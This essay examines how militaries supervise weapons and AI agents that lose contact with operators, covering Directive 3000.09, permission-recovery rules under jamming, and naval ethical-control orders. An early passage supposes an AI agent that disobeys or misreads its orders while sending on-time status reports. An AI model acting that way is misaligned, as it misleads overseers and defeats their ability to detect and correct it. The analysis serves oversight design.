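A five-hour rule would have raised the alarm over the Indianapolis at 16:00 on 31 July, about 40 hours after the sinking. No check on arrivals could have helped during roughly the first 35 of those hours, because the ship was not yet due. The Navy Department estimated that under normal procedure a search would have begun on the morning of 1 August, about a day before Gwinn saw the oil. Even a day was a long time for men in waterlogged life jackets, and the Navy had an interest in making the misread rule look less harmful. Its estimate also rests on what it considered a normal pace of inquiry.

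Searchers also would not have known from the alarm where to look, because the ship could have sunk anywhere along the roughly 1,200-nautical-mile route from Guam to Leyte.

The loss of the nuclear submarine USS Scorpion in 1968 shows these limits in a case where headquarters responded promptly to a missed arrival. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)* records that the submarine gave its last position, south of the Azores, on 21 May. The Navy Memorial's *USS Scorpion* dates the loss to 22 May. Smyers and Freeman's *A Tragic Anniversary* (2024) reports that the boat was due at Norfolk, Virginia, at 1 p.m. on 27 May and had failed to answer a series of messages. RealClearHistory's *Did Soviet Union Sink U.S. Sub Scorpion?* (2018) says the Navy declared it missing at 3:15 p.m. that day. Headquarters therefore reacted within hours of the due time, but about five days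 after the loss. All 99 men aboard were dead, and the Navy did not find the wreck until the end of October.

More frequent reports would shorten the delay and narrow the search. Time argued in 1968 that if the Scorpion had signaled its position every 24 hours, the Navy would at least have known roughly where it lay. Accounts differ on whether it was supposed to. A Navy radioman quoted by HistoryNet remembered that the boat was on a 24-hour check report, and that a missed report caused little concern because submarines were often late for innocent reasons. If he was right, the Navy had a daily check but had come to treat it much like the second row of the table. Reporting windows can serve the same purpose for a land unit if crews keep to them closely enough that a missed report is still cause for concern.

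A schedule of this kind cannot detect trouble that leaves a unit able to arrive and report on time. A sunken cruiser cannot send a routine message, but an AI agent that has misunderstood or is disobeying its orders can. Engineers could make the message even less informative by having a separate program send it at fixed times, since headquarters would then learn only that this program was still running. If a drone struck the wrong building and flew home on schedule, its supervisors would have to find the mistake in its records or hear about it from someone on the ground.

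## US rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators

An overdue time sets when headquarters should start worrying about a silent drone, but it doesn't limit what the drone may attack in the meantime. For US forces, that limit comes mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs how the department designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. The directive is department policy rather than law, and it doesn't bind other agencies. Human Rights Watch points out that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

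The directive's 2012 version is still on the Pentagon's website, although the 2023 text canceled it. Only the 2012 version has a clause about what a weapon must do when its communications link fails, so anyone who looks up the rule on lost communications can easily find the wrong one.

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that requires the Pentagon to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the department met it, and a new text could change any of the current provisions. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of a revision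 that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or curtails human judgment over the use of force. Congress may also legislate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved detailed rules, while the House version mostly directs the Pentagon to update the directive. It is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the Senate's rules.

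### The clause that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Engineers had to design such weapons on unmanned platforms, such as remotely operated armed drones, so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and attack new targets by themselves. The weapons could still attack targets that an authorized operator had already chosen.

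The clause was part of a list of weapons that could skip a review by senior officials, so it was narrower than an outright ban. A designer who wanted a drone to choose its own targets after losing its link could still ask those officials for approval.

The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system." Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that any weapon with an autonomous mode therefore needs review. A drone whose software started selecting targets when the link failed would have such a mode, so the 2023 text still implies most of the old rule.

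The current policy no longer includes the 2012 instruction to design for a lost link. The exemption now depends on what the designers intend, but a drone with no intended autonomous mode could still do something dangerous when its link drops, for instance because of a coding error. The Department of Defense would class that as a failure, and its glossary lists both communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. But designers only have to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is less strict than the flat requirement in the 2012 clause.

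### Limits on time and place

The 2023 directive's most important provision for a weapon out of contact requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period, an area and any other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The provision does not mention communications. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. The 2012 text limited only time. He also notes that "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard than the 2012 text's "ensure".

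A weapon that has lost contact cannot get input from its operator, so it has to stop when it reaches a limit. Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to attack radars in one valley until 15:00, and it loses contact at 14:20. It may keep hunting for the remaining forty minutes, because losing contact does not put it outside its limits, but at 15:00 it has to stop attacking. The directive lets the designers decide whether the munition then flies home, lands or destroys itself.

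The directive sets no maximum period for operating without contact, so the same officer could have chosen midnight as the limit. Its protection therefore depends heavily on the constraints officers write before a mission.

The 2012 rules required a weapon at its limits to "seek" operator input, while the 2023 rules require it to "obtain" that input. The change helps because a munition that requested input and received no reply arguably satisfied the old wording, whereas the new wording requires a reply.

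Listening silence complicates this because the weapon is allowed to receive instructions but not to request them. An operator could extend the time limit without a request, but she would be prolonging an attack without knowing what the weapon had found or already hit.

### Senior review and its exemptions

The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. The officials check the limits on time and area, the testing against a realistic enemy, the legal review, and whether trained operators have clear ways to switch functions on and off. They do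 not have to set or approve a maximum time without contact. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, and a lost link affects each of them differently.

| Weapons that skip senior review | What a lost link does |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | The operator cannot select new targets, so the weapon may attack only those already selected |
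| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks | People on the spot may still be able to shut the weapon down, unless it stands somewhere else |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles or vessels | There may be nobody close enough to intervene |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as some forms of electronic attack | The weapon may continue within its limits, but nobody can correct it |

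In the last three groups the exemption covers only attacks on equipment, not on people.

The two exemptions for operator-supervised weapons make sense only if somebody can intervene. Scharre explains that under the 2012 rules, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, and one of them could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text dropped that condition for networked defense and added the exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. Supervision of these weapons can now depend entirely on a data link, which can be jammed by an enemy or turned off on a commander's order.

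The glossary gives some support for a strict reading of the rule. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed. Degraded communications count as a cause of failure, so a supervised gun on an unmanned vessel would seem to need a second way for operators to stop it, such as a separate receiver. But the wording also allows a looser reading, and a Navy lawyer could reply that the definition concerns the gun's design, so the gun keeps its exemption while the link is down.

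Outsiders cannot tell which reading the department uses. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

### The missing human in the loop

The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not require a "human in the loop", meaning that a system must stop and wait for a person's approval before it attacks. Many people believe that US policy does require this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the earlier version of the directive had no such requirement either. It quotes General Mike Murray, then the head of Army Futures Command, who said in 2021 that a lethal effect against another human required a human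 in the decision, and that he thought this was well within current policy.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," rather than a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch objects that the department defines neither what is appropriate nor who decides. This vagueness matters for a weapon out of contact because an officer who chooses the munition, the valley it searches, the hours it operates and the type of radar it attacks has exercised judgment before launch, and reviewers may accept that as enough. A rule requiring a human in the loop would be simpler to apply, since it would bar a weapon with no link from attacking anything new.

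Bloomberg News reviewed an April 2026 revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, in a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions at present, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance covers current conduct, and the directive would not prevent a change.

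Under emissions control, the human monitoring such a system would learn of its actions only afterwards.

### Ordered silence and agents without weapons

The 2023 directive has no provision for radio silence ordered by a weapon's commanders. It mentions communications only as something that can go wrong. It defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended, and a drone that stops transmitting on orders is performing as intended. The provisions on failure therefore apply to a jammed drone but arguably not to the same drone under emission control (EMCON), although its supervisors may be equally unable to watch or stop it.

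Other provisions, including the limits on time and area, apply regardless of why a weapon is silent. The Department of Defense also requires combatant commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. If a weapon was tested only with a working link, a commander who orders it to go silent may be using it outside its approval. This could be a strong safeguard, but only if the test records and the approval state how long the weapon may operate without contact. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need an update, and a definition of ordered silence would be a modest addition.

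The gap is wider for AI agents because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. During radio silence, an agent running on a server in a battalion's command vehicle could move an unarmed reconnaissance drone, reroute supply trucks, search a database or reassign medics without falling under the directive. If the agent is part of a weapon system, the directive covers its work identifying and prioritizing targets, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those functions. A separate planning agent that gives a gun crew a list of targets probably falls outside the directive, even if the crew attacks everything on the list.

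The directive also contains few rules on honest reporting. It requires weapons to give their operators "transparent feedback on system status" and to use technology that the relevant personnel can audit. But it does not require an account of a period of silence once contact returns, set a deadline for one, or specify which events a system must record. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that systems with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make it very hard to check whether an attack was lawful.

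### Losing and regaining permission

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli examines what should happen when a weapon regains contact or sensor data. He uses the term "permission state" for the actions that a weapon's software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. Engineers decide the conditions under which the software will act, even though commanders hold the legal authority.

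His example is a loitering munition inside an area that a commander has approved. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the munition gets a clean position fix. If the software restores permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold, the munition may attack despite a long run of bad readings just before.

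Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permissions "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon would lose a permission as soon as a related condition failed, and regain it only after sustained good evidence, independent confirmation, new operator input or some combination of these. Engineers call this asymmetry hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the heating doesn't switch constantly around 20. Without such a margin, a weapon's permissions can switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls permission flapping.

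If an enemy repeatedly jams for eight seconds and pauses for two, a simple threshold restores permission to attack six times a minute, for a total of 12 seconds. A rule that requires 30 unbroken seconds of good evidence never restores it, because no pause in the jamming lasts longer than two seconds.

The six short windows are dangerous because the enemy chooses when they open. The enemy could show the weapon a decoy during the two clean seconds and hide evidence that contradicts it during the next eight.

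In general, if the evidence is good for *c* seconds out of every *p*, a simple threshold grants permission for this share of the time:

c / p

A rule that requires *T* seconds of unbroken good evidence grants it for a smaller share, and never grants it if *c* is no longer than *T*:

(c − T) / p

Four invented patterns show how the rules compare, with *T* set at 30 seconds:

| Condition of the evidence | Simple threshold | 30-second rule |
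|---|---|---|
| Two clean seconds in every 10 | 20% of the time | Never |
| A one-second burst of jamming every 30 seconds | 97% | Never |
| Forty clean seconds in every 50 | 80% | 20% |
| No enemy, but very brief random dropouts, one every 20 seconds on average | Nearly all the time | 22% |

The last row uses a different formula because the dropouts are random. The chance of 30 seconds without a dropout is e^(−30/20), or about 22%. A long persistence rule can therefore disable a weapon for most of its mission even when no enemy is involved. Oktenli does not want one number for every weapon, because a munition near civilians can usually wait half a minute but a short-range defense against a mass of incoming missiles cannot.

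In Iraq in 2003, restoring a weapon's permission to fire led to a friendly-fire accident. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the Army put its launchers on standby after a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered the launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare, but the change automatically set off an engagement against another friendly aircraft. Because a person gave that order, the accident does not test a 30-second rule for sensor data. It does support requiring separate confirmation before a weapon uses a permission it has just regained.

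### Putting the rule into practice

Oktenli wants designers to list the evidence required before the software may perform each type of action. Navigating, transmitting, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out would have separate lists. Permission would lapse if the target track, the navigation solution or the version of the AI model changed before the weapon acted. Testers would jam and deceive the weapon, plot its permissions over time, and look for any that came back too soon.

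He argues that existing policy leaves room for all this. By his account, DoD Manual 5000.101 requires operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include cognitive electronic attack and adversarial inputs, which are data made to mislead a model. Testers must also explore failed and degraded states over the system's life. The manual does not yet make the permission state over time a standard measurement. The recovery rule would also fit conveniently in Directive 3000.09, because testers already have to track changes in a weapon's state transition matrix, which describes how it can move from one operating state to another.

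Ordered silence fits into this scheme once planners have decided what depends on the link. If a weapon may attack only while in contact with an operator, an order to go silent immediately removes its permission to attack. Otherwise, the order doesn't change what the weapon may hit. Oktenli's list of actions includes transmitting, so planners could also specify what would restore a weapon's permission to transmit during a silence. They might let it break silence to report that it had struck the wrong building, but not merely because it was lost.

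The scheme is useful but incomplete for an AI agent. Software can measure the health of a sensor or the age of a position fix, but it has no comparable way to measure whether an agent has misunderstood its orders. Every reading could be good while the agent's plan was wrong. A permission state would still limit the harm by blocking some actions, whatever the agent's reasons.

### Does jamming then create a sanctuary?

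An enemy who knows that jamming removes a weapon's permission to attack has a reason to jam constantly for protection. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking links, navigation and sensors, and that leaving a weapon with full permission does not defeat those attacks but lets it fire on worse information. He would have planners define, before the mission, a minimum set of actions the weapon may take even in poor conditions. It could continue navigating, maintain a track, relay data or return to a set area. Some types of target might stay open to attack if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside.

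This answers much of the objection, but part of it is still right. Any target that needs outside confirmation is safe while the jamming lasts, and a sensible enemy will put valuable things in that category. How well this works depends on the target. Onboard sensors might identify a warship on the open sea well enough, but they are much less likely to show whether a truck in a town is carrying shells or a family.

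Persistence rules also have a weakness that Oktenli does not discuss. They stop the enemy from choosing when the weapon fires, but they make it easier for the enemy to keep it from firing at all. Under a 30-second rule, a one-second burst of jamming every half minute is enough to keep the weapon from ever attacking, as the second row of the table shows. Oktenli does note that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, but he treats this as a reason to distrust a simple threshold.

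That is often a good trade near civilians, where a missed attack does less harm than a mistaken one, but a bad one for a ship under missile attack. Planners can reduce the drawback with the other routes to recovery, such as fresh operator input or a second sensor that the jamming doesn't affect. Oktenli's article offers reasoning but no test results, so the size of the drawback in practice is unknown.

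### Five seconds for a human decision

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. The group worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without examining it. Time pressure makes this bias worse, and the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds.

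The five-second figure comes from research on how fast people come to understand a situation. People need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Part of the evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so five seconds is a rough guess for someone who has to tell a friendly jet from a missile. The group calls five seconds a bare minimum and adds that operators also need training and displays that show the basis for a recommendation.

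Commanders could waive the requirement for a mission if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot afford any delay would be exempt.

When a weapon has lost its link, the effect of the rule depends on what happens after the five seconds run out. If the weapon attacks unless somebody objects, a drone that is out of contact would pause for five seconds and then fire, which repeats the flaw in command by negation. If the weapon needs human approval, it cannot attack a newly found target while the link is down. The proposal suggests that approval is needed, because it aims to turn fully autonomous engagements into semi-autonomous ones, in which the system waits for a human to approve. Attacking a new target without a link would then require a waiver or an exemption.

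The group considers lost communications the strongest argument for autonomy, since a weapon that needs a link would otherwise become inactive. It also considers this the situation with the highest risk of an unintended attack, because nobody can recall the weapon. Waivers would probably be most common in this situation.

Ordered radio silence suits a waiver system fairly well, because the commander knows in advance when contact will end and can justify the decision. Jamming comes without notice, so a cautious commander might sign a waiver before every mission in case the link failed, and waivers would soon become routine. Congress could make that harder by limiting each waiver to a stated period, area and type of target. Lawmakers could also use the notifications to count how often commanders expected their weapons to attack without contact.

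### The duty to call off an attack

International law expects attackers to be able to call off an attack, though it sets no specific time limit. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it, though most of its allies have. Directive 3000.09 separately requires those who use autonomous weapons to follow the law of war and applicable treaties.

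Radio silence makes it hard to decide when something has "become apparent". Suppose a school bus stops beside a radar while a munition circles above. An operator watching the video would have to call off the attack if the likely harm had become excessive. During a complete communications shutdown, no person sees the bus, and the attack stops only if the software can recognize the change.

Lawyers might therefore look at the planning instead, because Article 57 also requires feasible precautions beforehand. A commander who lost the link to jamming can say that she had no way to cancel the attack. A commander who ordered radio silence has a harder case, since she could often have left the weapon with a receiver and kept the ability to send it a stop order. She may still have had good military reasons for the silence, and those count in deciding what was feasible.

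States have discussed rules specific to autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly in UN talks in Geneva, but had not agreed on a treaty by early October 2026. The expert group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. It reports to a review conference due later in the year. In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries in favor of a treaty, while the United States opposed one and argued for voluntary commitments.

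Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that standard, negotiators would still have to decide whether human control before launch is enough for a weapon that nobody can reach afterwards. If it is, much of what Directive 3000.09 permits while a weapon is out of contact could continue. Otherwise, a state that orders a weapon to stop receiving signals would also have to ensure that the weapon stops selecting targets.

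## Written orders for unmanned vessels that cannot call home

A commander who cannot reach a weapon after launch controls it almost entirely through the orders she gave beforehand. Since 1994, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have studied how to write such orders for unmanned vessels. Their Ethical Control project is part of Network Optional Warfare, the school's concept for fleets that stay hidden by communicating as little as they can. Wayne Hughes, who wrote on fleet tactics, coined the term "Network Optional Warfare" to contrast with network-centric warfare, in which ships exchange data constantly.

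Under the concept, ships keep radio silence and use channels an enemy is unlikely to intercept, such as light signals. A signal book gives each short code one exact meaning, so a few words can replace a long exchange. The Naval Postgraduate School adds that a ship with fewer open connections gives hackers less to attack.

An unmanned vessel in such a fleet might go for days without new instructions. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* calls for it to comply with its commander's intent throughout. The project would structure orders well enough that a commander can be confident the vessel will do what she ordered and nothing she prohibited.

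### Why the orders have fixed branches

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) traces the design to two robot submarines. Phoenix, which the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s, carried a separate computer that stood in for the captain and used general logical reasoning. It worked well, but its builders realized they could not, in general, prove that such reasoning would carry out a given mission correctly. Aries, which replaced it in the early 2000s, moved between a limited number of states by fixed rules, so the researchers could check every possible outcome and confirm that its missions did what they intended.

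Neither submarine had ethical limits in its software. In the early 2010s, the researchers decided that experiments with larger and more powerful robots would need such limits. Until then, each phase of a mission had ended in success or failure. The researchers added a third outcome, the exception, for cases where the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to.

The missile maker Raytheon paid for the 2019–2020 stage of the work, and Wu was one of its engineers. The company stood to benefit from the finding that people can keep control of armed unmanned systems.

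### How an order goes from paper to vessel

Planners divide the mission into phases and write it in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a fixed vocabulary close to ordinary naval terms. Officers can read the order, and software can convert it into the command languages of different robots. An officer should approve the order only if she understands it and thinks her own crew could carry it out.

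One phase of an order to track a lifeboat might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stay within 200 meters of the lifeboat until another vessel takes over |
| Constraint | Keep enough fuel to return to the ship |
| On success | Return to the ship |
| On failure (the lifeboat is lost from view) | Search again from its last position, at most three times, then return |
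| On exception (fuel is about to fall below the reserve) | Drop a beacon and return |

Software then breaks the order into three-part statements, such as "tracking the lifeboat / leads on failure to / a new search". The terms come from the project's Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines missions, goals, constraints and vehicles and how they relate. A reasoning program can use these definitions to check for contradictions and missing prerequisites. For example, it could detect that an order both requires the vessel to broadcast the lifeboat's position and forbids it to transmit, provided that planners had entered both instructions as formal statements.

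Finally, planners run the order in a simulator that models how the vehicle moves, and revise the order if something goes wrong.

The fixed branches keep the number of cases small. If a mission has eight phases, as the school's simulated rescue of a sailor does, and each phase can end in three ways, there are at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences of outcomes, and a computer can easily run them all. Loops would make the number unlimited, so each loop needs a stopping condition, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a low battery. Waiting needs a stopping condition too. In an example from the report, a vehicle that meets an exception during launch holds its position or awaits further instructions, but a vessel out of contact could wait for them until its power ran out.

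These checks can show that an order is consistent, but not that it is right. An order to sink every ship in a strait would pass unless someone had also encoded a rule against it. The checks also assume that the vessel can correctly judge "success" and "failure". They can establish what it will do once it has found the lifeboat, but its sensors still have to distinguish a lifeboat from a fishing boat.

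Much of the system was also unfinished in 2020. Brutzman and colleagues left automatic testing of every sequence and a more formal treatment of constraints for later work. Their command for monitoring transmissions did not yet distinguish sending from receiving, a distinction a fleet would need before using the command under listening silence.

### Four missions and four qualifications

The paper presents four scenarios of increasing difficulty. Two involve rescue, which the paper calls "lifesaving force" because rescue needs the same discipline as lethal force.

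When a sailor falls overboard, an unmanned aircraft or boat finds him and follows him until he is safe. The ship is close enough for an operator to steer the vehicle by hand or order it away if it gets in the rescuers' path. If the vehicle instead goes to a lifeboat over the horizon, contact may fail, so the commander has to specify its default behavior in advance. Another ship might also take over supervision partway through.

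In the third scenario, armed unmanned vessels overtake pirates who are trying to seize a merchant ship. They approach, give warnings and attack only if a human commander orders it. In an added dilemma, the vessels run low on ammunition, and the team must choose whether they keep fighting or stand in reserve.

In the last scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals near a group of unmanned vessels guarding a task force. The scenario has two endings. In one, the vessels follow a simple cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. They detect a threatening signal and attack at once, which the paper counts as a war crime. In the other, they compare the signal with other evidence about the ship and need a human to confirm what it is and authorize any attack. That requirement is not met, so they hold their fire, send an alert and start looking for whoever planted the signal.

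The authors derive a qualification level from each scenario, much as sailors qualify for duties on a ship:

| Level | Scenario | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Sailor overboard | Help save lives in close coordination with its commander |
| 2. Intermediate | Lifeboat | Help save lives far from its commander |
| 3. Advanced | Pirates | Use lifesaving or lethal force on long missions, with restraint throughout |
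| 4. Operational standard | Hospital ship decoy | Use lifesaving or lethal force against a deceptive enemy, with human confirmation of the target and authorization |

Testers would try to make each vehicle break its constraints, and would keep a certification record for every version of its hardware and software. Each update would therefore need a new record, which addresses the problem of engineers changing an AI model after its rehearsals.

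The two endings of the decoy scenario make a good case against attacking on a single signal. They make a weaker case for human confirmation, because the second group of vessels both checks more evidence and needs a human's approval, and either change alone might have saved the hospital ship. The endings also follow from the paper's own diagrams, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

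### Signed messages and ordered records

A vessel that seldom receives messages from its commander must be able to verify that each one is genuine. Brutzman and colleagues propose compressing, signing and encrypting every message. Compression shortens the transmission, the signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it, and encryption hides its content. The signature and encryption stay with the message, so they still protect it if it passes through an insecure network or sits in a vessel's memory for a week. The vessel would also encrypt the data it collects so that an enemy who captured the vessel could not read them.

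The paper also proposes a ledger of all messages sent and received, in strict order and without gaps. It suggests a blockchain, a shared record that makes later changes easy to detect. In its example, an enemy captures a vessel, disables its safeguards and uses it to attack a neutral ship, then blames a rogue robot or a rogue commander. The ledger would show that the vessel's own commander never ordered the attack. This would help investigators, though a neutral government might reasonably doubt a ledger kept only by the navy under suspicion.

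Numbering the messages is less helpful while the silence lasts. A vessel that receives messages 7 and 9 can tell that it missed message 8. But if an enemy blocks everything after 7, the vessel cannot tell whether messages are being blocked or the commander has sent nothing new. The commander could solve much of this problem by broadcasting a signed message at fixed times, even when she has no news. The vessel would then notice a missing broadcast, and under listening silence it would not have to reply.

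According to the paper, one missed message, perhaps one that needed a human's permission, can invalidate everything the vessel does afterwards and amount to a loss of control over lethal force. The ledger was still a proposal when the paper was written.

### When nobody can confirm the target

The report concludes that people can keep control of unmanned systems over long distances and periods, even when an enemy jams or deceives those systems. But the fourth qualification level relies on a human to confirm the target and authorize the attack, and radio silence or lost communications can prevent both.

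In the hospital ship scenario, the answer is that the vessels do not attack. Elsewhere the authors are more permissive. They allow human authorization "either in real-time or in advance", which includes permission stored in the vessel's memory. They also mention "time-outs for delegation" as one way to write rules of engagement into an order, but don't explain what happens when the time runs out. The phrase could mean that the vessel loses its delegated authority after a set time, or that it gains authority if nobody answers. During a silence these have opposite effects:

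| Rule in the order | Effect of losing contact |
|---|---|
| A human must approve each attack when it arises | The vessel holds its fire |
| The commander has stored her approval in advance | The vessel may attack whatever its software identifies as a permitted target |
| Delegated authority expires after a set time | The vessel may attack at first, then loses permission |
| Authority passes to the vessel if nobody answers within a set time | The vessel gains permission because of the silence |

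The fourth rule is command by negation with a clock attached, and an enemy could trigger it by jamming.

Although stored approval is easier to defend, it can replace only half of what the fourth level requires. Before the mission, a commander can authorize attacks on warships but cannot confirm that a ship nobody has seen yet is one. That confirmation is the step that would expose the decoy, and without it the vessel would have to rely on its own comparison of the evidence.

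The conclusion holds for limits on what a vessel may do. If the software and sensors work, a boundary, a deadline or a ban on attacking without approval works as well after a week of silence as in the first hour. The conclusion does not hold for human judgment about a particular target, because even if the order requires that judgment, a person still has to make it. A commander who wants that judgment while her vessels are out of contact has to accept that they may not fire when they should.

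It is uncertain how well even the limits would work at sea. When Brutzman and Blais (2021) summarized follow-on work in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, they were still preparing for field experiments. They planned to archive each test's orders, position tracks and sensor records so that others could replay it, since they considered experiments without such data unrepeatable.

### Commander's intent for a drone

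Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. His article for the Modern War Institute begins with jammed drones over Ukraine and proposes giving machines a version of commander's intent. He relies mainly on one part of commander's intent, the key tasks a force must carry out to reach the desired end state, because they are the easiest part to turn into instructions for a machine.

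In his fictional example, an Army unit sends small drones to look for enemy weapons that it has ranked by importance. Jamming cuts off contact with the operators, so the drones switch to the tasks the unit loaded before launch. Each one flies to the search areas in order and compares its camera images with the list of weapons. If the enemy has also disrupted satellite navigation, the drone works out its position from motion sensors and its own map of the ground. When it finds a match, it estimates the coordinates, flies back toward the place where it lost the link, and continues toward its operator until it can report.

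This design is attractive because the drone does something useful while out of contact and then returns to human supervision. It doesn't need authority to attack. Corbett notes that its report would probably lead another unit to fire, but people can still check the coordinates first. He says the necessary techniques exist separately, though no single military drone yet combines them.

The people who check the drone's report would be looking at old information. A drone that flies at 60 kilometers per hour and finds a rocket launcher 12 kilometers from the nearest point with a link needs 12 minutes to get back there, and the launcher may have moved by then. Flying back to report also suits jamming better than radio silence. A drone under orders not to transmit should not fly home and start sending just because it has received nothing, so it would have to be able to distinguish jamming from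 ordered silence.

Corbett's reduction of intent to key tasks has a significant drawback, because a drone with only a list of tasks would keep searching for rocket launchers after the battle had moved elsewhere. He accepts this limitation partly for safety, and recommends specific tasks with a clear end to keep humans involved in decisions to kill.

### Directives signed in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that a commander could sign an advance control directive to govern an autonomous system during a period when nobody could intervene. The model is the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient states which treatments she would accept if she became unable to decide for herself.

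Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with the limits of human attention as well as lost communications. A cyber defense may act too fast for anyone to follow, while an underwater vehicle may do so little for weeks that its supervisor stops paying attention. She would have commanders rehearse both in simulation, with the cyber defense slowed down and the underwater vehicle sped up to a human pace. They could then think through decisions they would have no chance to consider during the operation.

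The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would state the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also specify what happens to a damaged vehicle and what records the system must keep. The system would send those records to the commander when contact returned. This would fill part of the gap in US weapons policy, which does not require an account of a silent period.

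Consent matters to the analogy with a patient's directive, which carries more weight if the patient had several good conversations with her doctors and less if somebody misled her. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information is not fully responsible for what she signed. An officer who approved a directive without learning that the system confuses trucks with buses in fog could fairly object to being held fully responsible for it.

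A directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat full of civilians should help, even if this would reveal its position. The vessel could not contact its commander during radio silence, so she would need to have decided beforehand whether secrecy was worth the civilians' lives, and to have signed that decision.

Devitt acknowledges that medicine's experience with advance care directives is a reason for caution. She cites evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because the end of life rarely unfolds as anyone planned. A weapon that is out of contact also has no one to interpret its orders, whereas patients usually have relatives and doctors who can interpret a directive that doesn't fit the situation.

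Devitt replies that engineers can limit what a machine does, so a directive might work for a narrower set of functions. She adds that the system cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from its authorized actions. That is reasonable to expect of a system with fixed branches, but it would need proof for a system with a learned model, and Devitt accepts that the terms of the contract may not explain emergent behavior.

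### Command in place of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by the Australian team of Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, uses Devitt's phrase for a broader idea. Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons require meaningful human control, which the team takes to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Jamming can make this impossible, and a machine that has to wait for a human loses much of the advantage of autonomy.

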